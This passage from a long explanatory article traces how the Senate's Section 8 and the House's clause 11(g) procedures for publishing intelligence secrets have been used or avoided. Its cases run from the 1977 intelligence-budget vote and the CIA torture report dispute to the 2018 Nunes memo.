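The first of those opportunities dates from October 2004. Under the original procedure, the committee notified the president directly, and only the committee could refer an objection to the Senate. The party leaders had no formal role in either step.

Their role began with Senate Resolution 445, which mostly dealt with other matters. The 9/11 Commission had urged Congress to reorganize its committees to improve oversight of intelligence and homeland security, and the resolution was the Senate's response, as the Congressional Research Service's *S.Res. 445* explains. It ended term limits on the intelligence committee and let the party leaders choose its chair and vice chair. Trent Lott, a Mississippi Republican, introduced it on October 1, and the Senate passed an amended version eight days later by 79 votes to 6, according to the Congressional Research Service's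 *Senate Select Committee on Intelligence*.

The stated purpose was to make the committee more effective, which does not explain why the leaders needed a role in disclosure. Point of Order presumes that the Senate wanted to give the leaders a chance to settle a dispute before it became formal. That is plausible, since a president does not have to take a public position before receiving notice.

The change adds a consultation with no time limit, so a reluctant leader can stall a committee that wants to publish. It also gives the committee a possible second route to the floor if it cannot find a majority for referral. But the two leaders have to act jointly, and one of them normally belongs to the president's party, so they are most likely to use this power when the president is already isolated.

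### How the House version differs

The House created its own intelligence committee in 1977. Clause 11(g) of House Rule X resembles Section 8 in most of its early steps, including both five-day limits, but differs in important ways after the objection. House Republicans used the rule in January 2018. That month Reynolds, who studies Congress at the Brookings Institution, wrote that neither chamber had used its procedure since creating it.

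| | Senate (Section 8) | House (clause 11(g)) |
|---|---|---|
| Who hears of the committee's vote first | The two party leaders, then the president | The president |
| Who can refer an objection | The committee, or the two party leaders jointly | The committee, which adds a recommendation |
| How the chamber takes it up | Automatically, on the fourth session day after the report | On a motion by the committee's chair or, after four session days, by any representative |
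| Limit on debate | The ninth session day after the report | Two hours |
| If the chamber refuses to publish | The committee may not publish | The matter returns to the committee for further review |

A House chair cannot block the committee's decision by failing to act. Once the committee has referred an objection, the chair has four session days to move that the House consider it in closed session. After that, any representative can interrupt the day's business to make the motion, even one who does not sit on the committee and has never seen the material. But this right begins only after a referral. If the committee's majority lets the president's objection stand, other representatives cannot use clause 11(g) to overrule it, and the House rule gives party leaders no separate power to refer the question.

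The Senate automatically goes into closed session to consider a referred question, whereas in the House a member has to propose a closed session. The House then allows only two hours of debate, which is enough for a dispute over a short memo but would give representatives little time to understand a long report on a technical program that most of them had never heard of. Senators could spend several days on the same report before they had to vote.

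A refusal is more final in the Senate than in the House. If senators vote against publication and do not reconsider, the committee may not release the information. The Congressional Research Service notes that when the House rejects its committee's recommendation, the question goes back to the committee. The committee could then submit a narrower proposal that leaves out whatever worried the House.

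## Why has the Senate never carried the procedure through?

As far as is known, the full Senate has never voted under Section 8 on whether to publish a secret. Since 1976, several senators have wanted secrets published, but their efforts stopped in the Senate Intelligence Committee or never became Section 8 requests. In 2013, two members of the committee admitted they had not known the rule existed. Ignorance cannot be the whole explanation, because other senators knew about the rule and did not use it.

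### What "never used" means

In August 2013, before Reynolds described the procedure as unused, the McClatchy reporter Ali Watkins wrote in an article carried by the Anchorage Daily News that senators had never used Section 8. But the same article describes a senator asking the committee to publish part of a classified report, which looks like an attempt to take the procedure's first step.

It is easier to tell whether the later steps have been used than the earlier ones. A vote of the full Senate would be hard to miss, because Section 8 requires senators to cast it in open session. A member's request to the committee can stay private, and the public may never hear of one that fails. Bob Graham, a Florida Democrat who chaired the committee from 2001 to January 2003, said the committee took no vote to declassify anything in that time, but his statement covers at most two years of its history.

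### The vote on the intelligence budget

The Senate came closest to a decision in a dispute over whether to publish the total that the United States spent on intelligence each year. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Whether Disclosure of Funds for the Intelligence Activities of the United States* (1977) traces the dispute back to the Church Committee, which voted 8 to 3 in 1976 to publish the total. George Bush, then Director of Central Intelligence, appealed the decision, and President Ford wrote that publication could harm intelligence work abroad.

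Charles Mathias, a Maryland Republican who had voted to publish, then moved to refer the question to the full Senate. His motion passed 6 to 5. Several members who favored publication worried that if the committee acted alone, new oversight of the intelligence agencies might be harder to establish. Before the Senate took up the question, it adopted Resolution 400, which required the new intelligence committee to study the matter. The party leaders then agreed with the Church Committee to wait for that study.

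The Church Committee went through the main steps of Section 8 just before the rule existed. Section 8 would have made it harder for the leaders to shelve the question, because it requires the Senate to take up a referral within days.

Jimmy Carter was president by the time the new committee finished its study. He had no national security objection to publishing the figure and had authorized his intelligence director, Stansfield Turner, to release it. On May 25, 1977, the committee voted 9 to 8 to recommend that the Senate publish the total for the coming fiscal year.

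No witness had testified that releasing one year's total would damage national security. The eight opponents argued instead that if the government published the total every year, foreign analysts could look for sudden increases and work out what had caused them. William Colby, by then a former CIA director, told the committee that the cost of developing the U-2 spy plane had visibly raised the agency's budget and could have alerted the Soviet Union. The opponents also doubted that Congress could stop at one figure. The budget for atomic weapons had grown from one line in 1947 to 15 pages by 1974.

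This vote is sometimes hard to place in the history of Section 8 because the committee acted under a different part of the same resolution and the president had not objected. Without an objection, the committee could have published the figure itself under Section 8. It asked the full Senate instead, and in a later report the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence described the recommendation as still awaiting consideration there.

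Both chambers later voted several times against publishing the total, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Spending*. The Clinton administration released the figures for 1997 and 1998 on its own authority. In 2007, 30 years after a president first declined to object, Congress passed a law requiring publication every year. The Senate vote was 85 to 8, according to the National Coalition for History.

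### Graham's request in 2003

Graham made the request that Watkins described. In July 2003 he asked the committee to publish parts of the joint inquiry into the September 11 attacks that the Bush administration wanted to keep secret. They included the section on the support the hijackers had received in the United States.

He was refused in September, without a committee vote. Pat Roberts, the Republican chairman, and Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat, wrote that further release "could adversely affect ongoing counterterrorism efforts". They based this on testimony from intelligence officials and their own review. The "28 pages" stayed secret until 2016.

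Any current member of the committee could have demanded a vote under Section 8, but Graham was by then a former chairman, and the Anchorage Daily News reports no such demand from anyone else. The two leaders could therefore respond on the committee's behalf without the other members having to take a position.

Graham later argued that the inquiry had developed the material itself rather than simply receiving it from the executive. If he was right, the committee could have published without notifying the president, but his argument has the same weakness under Section 8 as Pike's claim about his committee's report.

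### The surveillance warnings of 2011 to 2013

Wyden's May 2011 speech about the Patriot Act began a longer campaign. He and Mark Udall, a Colorado Democrat also on the committee, kept publicly warning about secret law without revealing what it was. In 2013 Wyden tried to make James Clapper, the Director of National Intelligence, acknowledge that the government was collecting Americans' phone records, as The Intercept's *Ron Wyden Is Pissing Off the NSA’s Biggest Backers* (2026) recounts.

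Some months later Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA), leaked the proof. On June 5 *The Guardian* published a secret court order requiring the phone company Verizon to hand over call records daily. The next day, Holan (2013) returned to the two senators' letters in *In Context*, now that readers could see what the letters had been about. The government had persuaded the court that every American's phone records were relevant to foreign intelligence investigations.

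The warnings were accurate, but they did not start the public debate the senators wanted. Wyden credited Snowden with starting a conversation that Wyden himself had failed to start in two years. The program's critics on the committee often said its classification had prevented them from telling the public about it. When Watkins asked Wyden about Section 8 that August, Wyden said he hadn't known of it. Tom Coburn, an Oklahoma Republican on the committee, was also unaware of it.

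Wyden could have forced the committee to vote on releasing the court's interpretation. He might have lost, and the rules would then have barred him from publishing it himself, but he would have learned which of his colleagues supported releasing it.

### Wyden's letters in 2026

Wyden now knows about Section 8 but still relies on public warnings. The current dispute is about Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which lets agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a warrant. The agencies also collect many messages to and from Americans. Mother Jones' *Congress Is in Chaos Over a Surveillance Law* (2026) distinguishes two secrets that some press reports have confused.

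The older one is a legal interpretation of Section 702. According to Wyden, several administrations have relied on it and it directly affects Americans' privacy. In a March speech quoted in Schneier on Security's *Sen. Wyden Warns of Another Section 702 Abuse* (2026), he said that he had spent years asking various administrations to declassify it and that all had so far refused. He was still waiting for an answer from the current one. He predicted that Americans would be "stunned that it took so long", similar to his prediction in 2011.

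The second secret is a March 17 ruling by the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which supervises this kind of surveillance and works mostly in secret. The court found problems with the tools agencies use to filter the collected data, which allowed searches to escape the usual oversight.

Sen. Ron Wyden has tried to inform other members of Congress without informing the public. In April he told representatives that he was leaving a classified letter about the legal interpretation with the House's security office, according to his office. In June Wyden (2026) urged senators and their staff to read another classified letter, about the court ruling, at the Senate's security office. These letters would help if the full Senate ever voted on disclosure, because most senators do not otherwise see the committee's files.

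Wyden had more bargaining power on April 30, when the Senate's leaders needed every senator's consent to pass a 45-day extension of Section 702 quickly. He withheld his consent until Tom Cotton, the committee's Republican chairman, and Mark Warner, its senior Democrat, agreed to ask the executive to declassify the ruling. The American Prospect (2026) reports that Cotton had objected to a version of the extension that required declassification, so Wyden got a letter with no legal force. In the same debate, Cotton accused Wyden of "distorting highly classified material in public" and warned that there would one day be consequences.

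Cotton and Warner wrote on May 1 that they expected the ruling to be public within 15 days. The executive did not release it, according to *Wyden Statement on Trump Administration Ignoring Request from Senate Intelligence Committee Leadership*, from Sen. Ron Wyden's office. A separate law required publication within 180 days of the ruling. Baratta (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion* that this deadline passed on September 13 with no release. In October, Wyden and Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, wrote another letter about an unpublished surveillance court ruling. On November 24, the Electronic Privacy Information Center sued for the March ruling under the Freedom of Information Act.

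The Intercept and Mother Jones accounts of the spring dispute don't mention a request for a Section 8 vote. A vote could have produced an answer sooner than waiting for the legal deadline did, since even the slow case in the calendar above takes only 73 days.

### Why senators hold back

Ignorance of the rule fits best as an explanation for the years from 2011 to 2013. It does not explain why the Senate committee on missing Americans considered Section 8 and rejected it in the early 1990s, or Wyden's choices since 2013. Disuse may also cause ignorance, since new members have no past cases to learn from. Steven Aftergood of the Federation of American Scientists told Watkins that the power was not part of the senators' "conscious tool kit".

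The committee on missing Americans said it chose another route partly because the procedure's steps were burdensome. That explains less about the later cases, which stopped before those steps began. A senator can easily ask for a committee vote, but winning one is much harder, and none of these senators is known to have had a majority.

Party loyalty might be only part of the reason. In 2026 Republicans controlled the White House, the Senate and the committee, and Cotton resisted a legal requirement to publish the ruling. The 1977 vote was also partly partisan, with seven Democrats and two Republicans voting for publication and six Republicans and two Democrats voting against it. But in 2003 a Republican and a Democrat refused Graham together, and from 2011 to 2013 Wyden and Udall criticized a program run by a president of their own party.

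The next Congress will be a better test of whether party loyalty has been the main obstacle. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reports that control of both chambers is about to pass from the Republicans to the Democrats, while a Republican remains president. If party loyalty has been the main obstacle, a Democratic majority on the committee should be more willing to publish. Warner's position suggests this is far from certain. He signed the letter asking for the court ruling, but he also wants to renew Section 702, which lapsed in June, before the new Congress meets. Existing court orders allow the surveillance to continue until March 17, 2027.

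Senators may also fear that the executive will share less with them. Ford set a precedent when he cut off the Pike Committee, and Percy made the same argument when the Senate debated Section 8. The fear is reasonable, but it is hard to show that it decided any of these cases. Roberts and Rockefeller gave Graham a different reason, and Cotton complained that Wyden was misrepresenting secrets. By the autumn of 2026 the executive had disregarded the committee leaders' request and missed a legal deadline, so the committee had gained little cooperation on this ruling by holding back. But it still depends on executive agencies for almost everything else it knows.

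Lee Hamilton, a former chairman of the House Intelligence Committee, told Watkins that Congress had been "far too deferential to the president" over classification, and Graham drew the same lesson from his own refusal. But a vote against disclosure does not prove deference, because officials may have persuaded the senator. Some senators simply think disclosure is a mistake. In 1977, eight of the Senate committee's 17 members voted against publication even though the president had not objected.

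Fear of blame would also explain why senators kept avoiding a decision across these cases. The Church Committee voted to publish the budget total and then passed the question to the Senate, whose leaders put it off. Two senators answered Graham on behalf of a committee that had not voted. A senator who votes to publish may be blamed if someone dies, as critics blamed the congressional inquiries for Richard Welch's death in 1975, while one who does nothing can leave responsibility with the executive. Fear of blame probably explains more of the record than ignorance or procedural burden does, but this is an inference from what senators did, since none of them gave it as a reason.

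### Does an unused rule still give leverage?

Mort Rosenberg, a specialist in congressional oversight whom Reynolds quotes, thinks the rule can work without a final vote because its intermediate steps increase the pressure to compromise, and the president has to take personal responsibility for keeping the secret and explain why. Kate Martin, then director of the Center for National Security Studies, a civil liberties group, similarly told the Anchorage Daily News that releases are always negotiated and that the rule is one of Congress's tools in the negotiation.

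If they are right, the lack of Senate votes could be a sign of success, because officials would release material before a dispute reached a vote. But Martin added that the committee has to make sure the executive knows the committee can publish on its own, and she thought it had failed to do so in the previous decade. Members cannot threaten to use a power they do not know about, and officials have less reason to take a threat seriously if nobody has ever carried it out.

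The best evidence of leverage would be an internal memo in which officials agreed to a release because they expected a Section 8 vote. Testimony from both sides that a member's request had restarted a stalled negotiation would also help. Without such evidence, researchers could compare similar disputes to see whether agencies released more information, or released it sooner, when a member had invoked Section 8.

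The cases so far provide little evidence about whether a credible threat to publish would work. President George H. W. Bush released the records on missing Americans after an ordinary Senate resolution, without a Section 8 vote. In 2026 Wyden had leverage because the Senate needed his consent to an extension. The passage of the Cotton and Warner letter published in *Wyden Secures Commitment to Release Classified Surveillance Opinion Before FISA 702 Debate*, from Sen. Ron Wyden's office, contains an expectation and a date but no threat of a committee vote. The letter's failure shows that a polite request was not enough, but leaves open whether a credible threat to publish would have been.

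## What happened in the fight over the CIA torture report?

In December 2014 the Senate Intelligence Committee published a summary of its investigation into the CIA's secret imprisonment and torture of terrorism suspects after September 11, 2001. The committee had asked President Obama to declassify the summary instead of using Section 8, then spent four months arguing with his officials over what they had blacked out. The full report, about 6,700 pages long, remains secret.

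Dianne Feinstein, a California Democrat, chaired the committee from 2009 until January 2015. In *Senate Select Committee on Intelligence Study of the CIA's Detention and Interrogation*, Feinstein (2014) told the Senate on the day of publication that the CIA had held at least 119 people. She also said that until September 2006 the CIA had explained its interrogation methods only to the committee's chair and vice chair. The other members first heard about them on the day President George W. Bush revealed the program to the public.

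In December 2007 *The New York Times* reported that the CIA had destroyed videotapes of two prisoners' interrogations. Committee staff then read the agency's cables about those interrogations, which described far more brutal treatment than the CIA's director had. In March 2009 the committee voted 14 to 1 to investigate.

### The terms of access

Like the Church Committee, the investigators had to bargain for the CIA's files. On June 2, 2009, Feinstein and Christopher Bond, the Republican vice chairman, set out their terms in a letter to the CIA's director, Leon Panetta. The committee would own everything its staff wrote, even on the CIA's computers. Before publishing an unclassified report, it would send the text to the CIA "for classification review and, if necessary, redaction". Judge Cornelia Pillard quotes this promise in *Musgrave v. Warner* (2024), an appeals court decision about the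 full report. As in 1975, the executive had secured a review, but the passage she quotes does not cover what would happen if the committee rejected the result.

The staff reviewed more than six million pages of records. Republicans withdrew from the work in 2009 after the attorney general widened a criminal investigation of the interrogations. The investigation also prevented the committee from interviewing CIA officers, so the committee relied on documents and on interviews that the agency's inspector general had conducted.

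On December 13, 2012, the committee approved the report 9 to 6 and sent it to the executive branch, asking for comments by February 15, 2013. The CIA responded on June 27 and disputed many of the findings.

### The vote of April 3, 2014

After revising the report, the committee voted 11 to 3 to send the president a 480-page executive summary and 20 findings and conclusions. (Feinstein later told the Senate that the vote was 12 to 3, but the committee's staff gave the lower figure soon afterward.) *Intelligence Committee Votes to Declassify Portions of CIA Study* (Office of Sen. Dianne Feinstein, 2014) announced that the members had voted "to declassify" the material, though they had no power to do so.

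Marty Lederman, a law professor, asked the committee's staff what the vote had meant and published their answer in Just Security's *State of play of the SSCI report on the CIA interrogation program*. They told him that the committee "did not invoke Sec. 8" and had sent the documents to the president so that the executive branch could declassify them.

Feinstein had some reason to expect a quick result. Obama had said publicly that he was "absolutely committed" to declassifying the report. The draft already left out the real names of junior CIA staff and the countries where the agency had run prisons. On April 7 she asked the president to act "quickly and with minimal redactions" and to have the White House lead the review. She hoped the review would take 30 days.

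According to Mark Udall, who was still on the committee, the White House gave the job to the CIA instead. The agency was therefore making the first cuts to a report on its own conduct while in an open fight with the people who had written it. Udall (2014) recounted in *SSCI Study of the CIA's Detention and Interrogation Program* that CIA employees had searched the committee's computers in January because they suspected that its staff had obtained an internal CIA review. That document, the Panetta Review, supported many of the committee's findings. The CIA also asked the Justice Department to investigate the staff. The CIA's own inspector general later found no basis for that request and concluded that CIA employees had improperly accessed the computers.

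### What 15 percent removed

The summary came back on August 1 with about 15 percent of the text blacked out, which The Intercept equated to one word in seven. Clapper (2014), in *DNI Clapper Statement on the Minimal Redactions to Senate RDI Report*, stressed that officials had declassified more than 85 percent and that half of the redactions were in footnotes. But the committee cited its evidence in the footnotes. Human Rights First's *White House Defends CIA Redactions of Senate Torture Report* (2014) blacked out the same proportion of a statement by Obama on torture to show readers the effect.

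Feinstein refused to publish the summary in that form. In a statement on August 5, she said the redactions "eliminate or obscure key facts" that supported the committee's findings (Bennett 2014, *Senator Feinstein*).

One of those findings was that torture had not produced the intelligence the CIA claimed. The agency had credited its methods with 20 specific successes, including the operation against Osama bin Laden, but the committee rejected all 20 claims. It found that in some cases the government had obtained the information in another way. In others, what the prisoner said had played no part in the success, or the supposed plot had never been a real threat.

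The Intercept (2014) reported that the August version blacked out proof that intelligence credited to torture had come from other sources. To check such a claim, readers need to know the other source and, often, the date. Without those details, they could not have judged whether the committee or the CIA was right. Feinstein told NBC that without the evidence "we cannot sustain our findings".

The two sides also fought over pseudonyms. The committee had referred to CIA officers by false names that the agency had supplied, and the CIA wanted those removed too. Its spokesman, Ryan Trapani, argued that a false name gives little protection when dates, locations and other details about the person appear beside it. Udall replied that earlier government reports, including the 9/11 Commission's, had used pseudonyms. He said that the committee had asked the CIA for any case in which a pseudonym in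 the summary would expose an undercover officer, and that the agency could not provide one.

The CIA won this argument, and the published summary is harder to follow as a result. It did keep the pseudonyms Swigert and Dunbar for two outside psychologists, so readers can trace them through the text. They devised the interrogation techniques, used them on prisoners, and then assessed whether the prisoners were fit for more. The CIA paid the two men and their company more than $80 million.

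The published summary gives CIA officers no such labels. Officials blacked out one analyst's name at least three dozen times, according to an NBC News report quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *CIA analyst at the center of torture report is outed*. NBC reported, according to The Intercept (2014), that the analyst had taken part in interrogating Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, who planned the September 11 attacks. She had also watched interrogators waterboard another prisoner, Abu Zubaydah, and had ordered the detention of a man who turned out to have no connection to al-Qaeda. Someone reading only the summary could think three different officers did these things.

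Udall thought the redactions were also unfair to the rest of the agency, because they made the whole CIA look responsible for the work of a few people. Feinstein estimated that perhaps 40 to 50 people had made the decisions on detention.

Within ten days of publication, reporters had linked the episodes to the analyst, and the press soon named her. Removing the pseudonym had not kept her identity secret. People could evidently identify an officer from the surrounding details, which gives Trapani's warning some support.

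Outside researchers later recovered much of what the censors had removed, including many dates and places. For The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *The Boom and Bust of CIA's Secret Torture Sites*, reporters and an academic group, The Rendition Project, spent nine months comparing the summary with flight records, aviation contracts, court cases and prisoners' testimony. They continued the work in the Bureau's *CIA Torture Unredacted* (2019). A foreign intelligence service could presumably have done the same, but most readers could not.

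### Bargaining against the calendar

The negotiators started with more than 400 disputed redactions and, by Udall's account, reduced them to "just a few". The White House said the negotiators worked through more than 400 of the committee's requests for declassification. On December 8 it delivered a version with over 93 percent of the text declassified, so the talks had roughly halved the amount of redacted text. The committee published this version the next day, 250 days after the April vote, which was more than three times as long as the slow Section 8 case would have taken.

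Two possible ways to release the report without the executive's consent were under discussion during these months. Wyden had not known about Section 8 in August 2013, but by October he was explaining it in public. In July 2014 he told reporters that he was talking to colleagues about using it if the White House did not move quickly, according to Roll Call's *Wyden Ponders Release of CIA Torture Report Without White House Consent*. The White House replied that it wanted to finish as soon as possible but first had to protect Americans overseas, and it gave no date. The redacted summary arrived soon afterward, though there is no evidence that Wyden's remarks sped it up.

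The other idea was for Udall, who was about to leave the Senate, to read the text aloud in the Senate, as Gravel had done with the Pentagon Papers. Publication on December 9 made that unnecessary. The next day, Udall described findings from the Panetta Review in a Senate speech, although the CIA had refused to give the committee the full review. He said the review contradicted the agency's official response to the report, and he called on Obama to declassify the review.

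Feinstein also had a deadline, because Republicans were about to take control of the Senate and a Republican would chair the committee from January 2015. Each week without agreement weakened her position, since the new chair might not publish the summary. Some people suspected the CIA of stalling until January, but Trapani denied it and blamed the delay on the committee's objections.

Feinstein told the Senate that she had considered delaying the report's release because of unrest in much of the world, but had decided that "there may never be the right time".

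### Did the committee give up its leverage?

Lederman thought the April vote was a sensible act of comity, the courtesy that one branch of government extends to another. The president could first say which passages, if any, he considered harmful, and if the committee agreed with him, there would be no dispute. Lederman believed the Senate had designed Section 8 for the rare case of a deadlock. He also shared Percy's worry that Congress would lose the executive's cooperation if it used Section 8.

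The blog Point of Order took the opposite view that August, after the redacted version had come back. Its post *SSCI's Approach to Releasing its Classified Report Weakens the Senate's Prerogatives* argues that Section 8 covers every committee decision to publish, not only those that reach the full Senate. The executive had received the report in December 2012, which left 16 months for informal talks before the April vote. The committee could have told the White House that a Section 8 vote was coming and waited for Obama to state his position. By asking him to declassify the summary, the committee made publication depend on his consent, and later presidents could cite that as a precedent.

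The 2009 letter to Panetta strengthens Lederman's case, although he believed at the time that the letter was not public. The committee had promised the CIA a review before publishing an unclassified report. If it had voted in April to publish without one, the agency could have accused it of breaking its promise, and the next committee to ask for sensitive files might have had more trouble getting them. The promise would also explain why the committee held a formal vote to request a review that Section 8 does not require.

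But the promise covered a review, and the CIA had completed one by August 1. Point of Order's argument is more persuasive for the period after that. Lederman himself set out the committee's options that week in Just Security's *Techniques that I believe and I think any fair-minded person would believe*. If the committee had voted to publish the blacked-out passages, Obama would have had to either accept publication or object personally. Objecting would have been awkward because he had promised to release the report and had just called the techniques torture. The committee also had almost five months to complete the procedure before control of the Senate changed.

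Feinstein might not have had the votes to override the president. The 11 members who voted in April to ask him to declassify included Saxby Chambliss, the Republican vice chairman, but some of them might not have been willing to overrule him. If every member had voted and no Republican had joined her, she would have needed all eight votes on her own side to override a president of her own party.

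Feinstein seems never to have explained her choice, and the blog Point of Order complained that no journalist had asked her about Section 8. In a reply to a reader, Point of Order doubted that comity was the real reason and guessed that she wanted to avoid taking personal responsibility or putting the president on the spot. Both guesses fit the pattern of senators avoiding this decision.

Feinstein's approach did get a detailed account of the program published before she lost the committee chair. A Section 8 vote might have kept the pseudonyms in the report, but it might also have failed and left her with less than she got by bargaining.

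### Where the full report went

Feinstein did not ask Obama to declassify the full report. In the foreword to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Committee Study of the Central Intelligence Agency's Detention and Interrogation Program* (2014), she explained that reviewing more than 6,000 pages would have significantly delayed the summary, and that decisions about the rest would come later. She sent copies of the full report to the White House, the CIA and several other agencies, hoping officials would learn from it.

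On January 14, 2015, Feinstein's successor as chair, Richard Burr of North Carolina, asked Obama to return every copy of the report immediately and to keep it out of the executive's record systems. Federation of American Scientists' *SSCI Wants Copies of Full Torture Report Returned* (2015) suggested that Burr likely wanted to prevent agency copies from becoming public under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public request records from executive agencies but not from Congress. Two days later, Feinstein wrote to Obama and asked him to keep the copies.

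The administration declined to return its copies of the report, at least without a court ruling, according to The Intercept's *One Year After the Senate Torture Report, No One's Read It* (2015). But officials made little use of them. A year after the summary came out, the article reported, government lawyers said the Justice Department had not even taken its copy out of the package.

The American Civil Liberties Union had meanwhile sued for the report under the Freedom of Information Act. It lost in May 2016 because of the committee's 2009 letter to Panetta. Edwards (2016) held for the appeals court in *American Civil Liberties Union v. Central Intelligence Agency* that the letter clearly stated the committee would control whatever its staff wrote, so the report remained a congressional record even when an agency held a copy. The committee had insisted on that term to keep the CIA from controlling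 its work, but the term also kept the report from the public.

Feinstein and some of her colleagues wrote to several officials urging them to treat the report as a federal record, but this did not change the outcome. In August 2024 another appeals court, the Second Circuit, reached the same conclusion in *Cox v. Dep't of Justice*, finding that the committee had done nothing since 2009 to give up control of the report.

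In late 2016, after Donald Trump won the presidential election, Senate Democrats feared that the new administration would destroy the remaining copies of the report. Obama placed one in his presidential papers but restricted access to classified material there for 12 years, the longest period the law allows. Feinstein welcomed the decision because it protected the report. Wyden thought it fell far short, and said that "this history belongs to the American people".

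Burr's staff asked for the other copies again in May 2017. This time the CIA, its inspector general and the Director of National Intelligence's office returned theirs. Riechmann (2017), in *Democrats say GOP is trying to bury torture report*, found that the FBI and the State, Justice and Defense departments still had their copies in early June. Burr could not recover every copy, because judges had ordered the government to preserve some as possible evidence in Guantánamo Bay prisoners' cases. One federal judge had a copy deposited with the court.

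### The suit against the committee

In 2021 Shawn Musgrave, a freelance journalist, sued the committee, which owned the report, and Mark Warner, by then its chair, after the committee failed to answer his request. He relied on the common law right of access. Judges developed this right to let people see public records, and people use it almost entirely for court documents. Musgrave wanted the court to make the committee seek the declassification review that Feinstein had left for later, and then give him only the text that the reviewers cleared.

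A district court dismissed the case in 2022 on two grounds, the Speech or Debate Clause and sovereign immunity, which protects the government from suits it has not consented to. On June 18, 2024, the appeals court unanimously upheld the dismissal on a narrower basis, relying only on the clause's protection for legislative documents. As Pillard explained, this protection prevents courts from forcing Congress to hand over such documents, even in a suit that could otherwise go ahead. The clause can also block a lawsuit entirely when it seeks to hold members liable for legislative acts.

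The Senate had authorized the committee to investigate intelligence agencies, and preparing a report on an authorized investigation is a legislative act. The report was therefore a legislative document, and no court could order the committee to release it. Musgrave objected that the committee had written it to inform the executive and the public, not to help senators make law. Pillard answered that the protection for legislative acts does not depend on the committee's motives. She added that, in any case, the Senate had passed limits on interrogation methods within a year of receiving the report, and members had cited its findings in the debate.

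The court did not decide whether sovereign immunity applied, or whether the common law right of access applies to Congress at all. It also did not consider whether judges should weigh the public's interest in the report against the committee's protection, because Musgrave had dropped his argument that they should.

The public may also be able to obtain the report through Obama's copy. The Intercept (2024) notes that this copy becomes open to requests under the Freedom of Information Act in 2029, but officials could still withhold whatever remains classified. Until then, the decision rests mainly with the committee, which Democrats controlled from 2021 until January 2025. Warner, the chair, had joined Feinstein in a 2017 letter to the attorney general about the report's status as a federal record, and Wyden, another member, had called for the report's declassification. There is no public sign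 that either asked for a Section 8 vote, and the full report is not known to have been released since the 2024 rulings.

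## What happened when the House used its version of the procedure?

On January 29, 2018, the House Intelligence Committee voted under clause 11(g) to publish a classified memo written by its Republican staff. A week later it voted to publish the Democrats' reply. No intelligence committee in either chamber is known to have held such a vote before. President Trump never formally objected to either memo, so the House did not have to decide whether to overrule him. Both memos were public by the end of February.

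### Two accounts of one warrant

Both memos concern Carter Page, a volunteer adviser to Trump's 2016 campaign. On October 21, 2016, after Page had left the campaign, the Justice Department and the FBI obtained an order from the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court to monitor him. Judges renewed the order three times, which allowed surveillance until late September 2017.

The Republican memo is usually called the Nunes memo, after the committee's chairman, Devin Nunes of California. In the memo, which the White House (2018) attached to a letter to Nunes, his staff accused officials of keeping relevant facts from the court. They wrote that research by Christopher Steele, a longtime FBI source, was an essential part of the case against Page. Steele had received more than $160,000 from the Democratic Party and Hillary Clinton's campaign, through a law firm and a research firm, to look for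 damaging links between Trump and Russia. None of the four applications to the court mentioned these clients.

Adam Schiff, then a representative and the committee's senior Democrat, led the response. *Correcting the Record* (2018), by the House Intelligence Committee's Democrats, argued that the FBI had begun its investigation seven weeks before Steele's reports reached the investigators. The Democrats also wrote that the Justice Department had made only narrow use of those reports and had other reasons to suspect Page, whom Russian spies had once tried to recruit.

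The two sides agreed on more than the tone of their memos suggested. Both wrote that information about another campaign adviser, George Papadopoulos, had started the investigation. The Democrats did not claim that the applications named Steele's clients. They wrote that the department avoids naming Americans in such filings, and that it had told the court that the person who hired Steele was probably looking for material to discredit Trump's campaign. The memos contradict each other on other points, including the testimony of Andrew McCabe, the FBI's deputy director. The Republicans wrote that he had testified that officials would not have sought the warrant without Steele's work, and the Democrats denied that he had said so. Neither side published the testimony with its memo, so readers could not tell who was right.

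### The vote of January 29

Most of the committee could not check the evidence either. The Justice Department had restricted the underlying files to a few aides and to the chairman and the senior Democrat, either of whom could send another member instead. Nunes sent Trey Gowdy, a fellow Republican, so Gowdy and Schiff were the only members who had read the files.

The opening pages of the House Intelligence Committee's *Business Meeting* (2018) list 12 Republicans and nine Democrats as present. *It Was Worse than You Think* (Jurecic, 2018) summarizes the rest of the transcript. Peter King, a New York Republican, had asked for the memo's release under clause 11(g). Schiff moved to postpone the vote until the FBI and the Justice Department had reviewed the memo and briefed the members. Nunes refused to be "briefed by people that are under investigation by this committee". Schiff said nobody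 had formally told him of any such investigation. The Republicans defeated his motion and approved publication, which every Democrat voted against.

The Republicans also voted against publishing the Democratic reply at the same time as the Nunes memo. Mike Conaway of Texas said the rest of the House should have time to read the reply first, as it had with the memo, which representatives had been able to read since January 18. Schiff said the aim was to let the majority "set a certain narrative for a week or so". The Federation of American Scientists quoted him in a post that questioned the Republicans' good faith and contrasted them with Feinstein, who had released a harsh Republican rebuttal together with her committee's findings on the CIA.

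The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, supports Congress's right to release secrets, but POGO's *The Memo* criticized this vote because the Republicans had chosen not to learn what was in the underlying documents. Clause 11(g) did not forbid members from judging a release to be in the public interest without reading the evidence behind it. When Jurecic and a colleague asked the office of every Republican on the committee except Nunes whether the member trusted the memo's factual conclusions, only three said yes.

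The Justice Department had described the planned release as "extraordinarily reckless". Christopher Wray, the FBI's director, first saw the memo the day before the vote. After the vote, the FBI publicly expressed "grave concerns about material omissions of fact". Clause 11(g) has no provision for complaints about accuracy. The president can certify that publication threatens the national interest, but a one-sided memo may mislead the public without endangering anyone.

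### A vote to disclose becomes a request to declassify

Reynolds noted it was unclear whether anyone in the executive branch had formally asked the committee to keep the memo secret. The Justice Department and Wray wanted Nunes to hold the memo back, while Trump reportedly favored its release. When the president and agencies disagree, the rule gives the president the final decision within the executive branch, because agencies can ask for secrecy but only the president can object to release.

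On January 31 Schiff announced that Nunes had sent the White House a different version of the memo from the one the committee had voted on, and he argued that the vote did not cover it. In one passage about the applications' use of a Yahoo News article, the Republicans had changed "relied heavily" to "cited extensively". The rule authorizes the release of "information" and does not mention drafts, so a change of wording that revealed no further secrets probably did not need a new vote.

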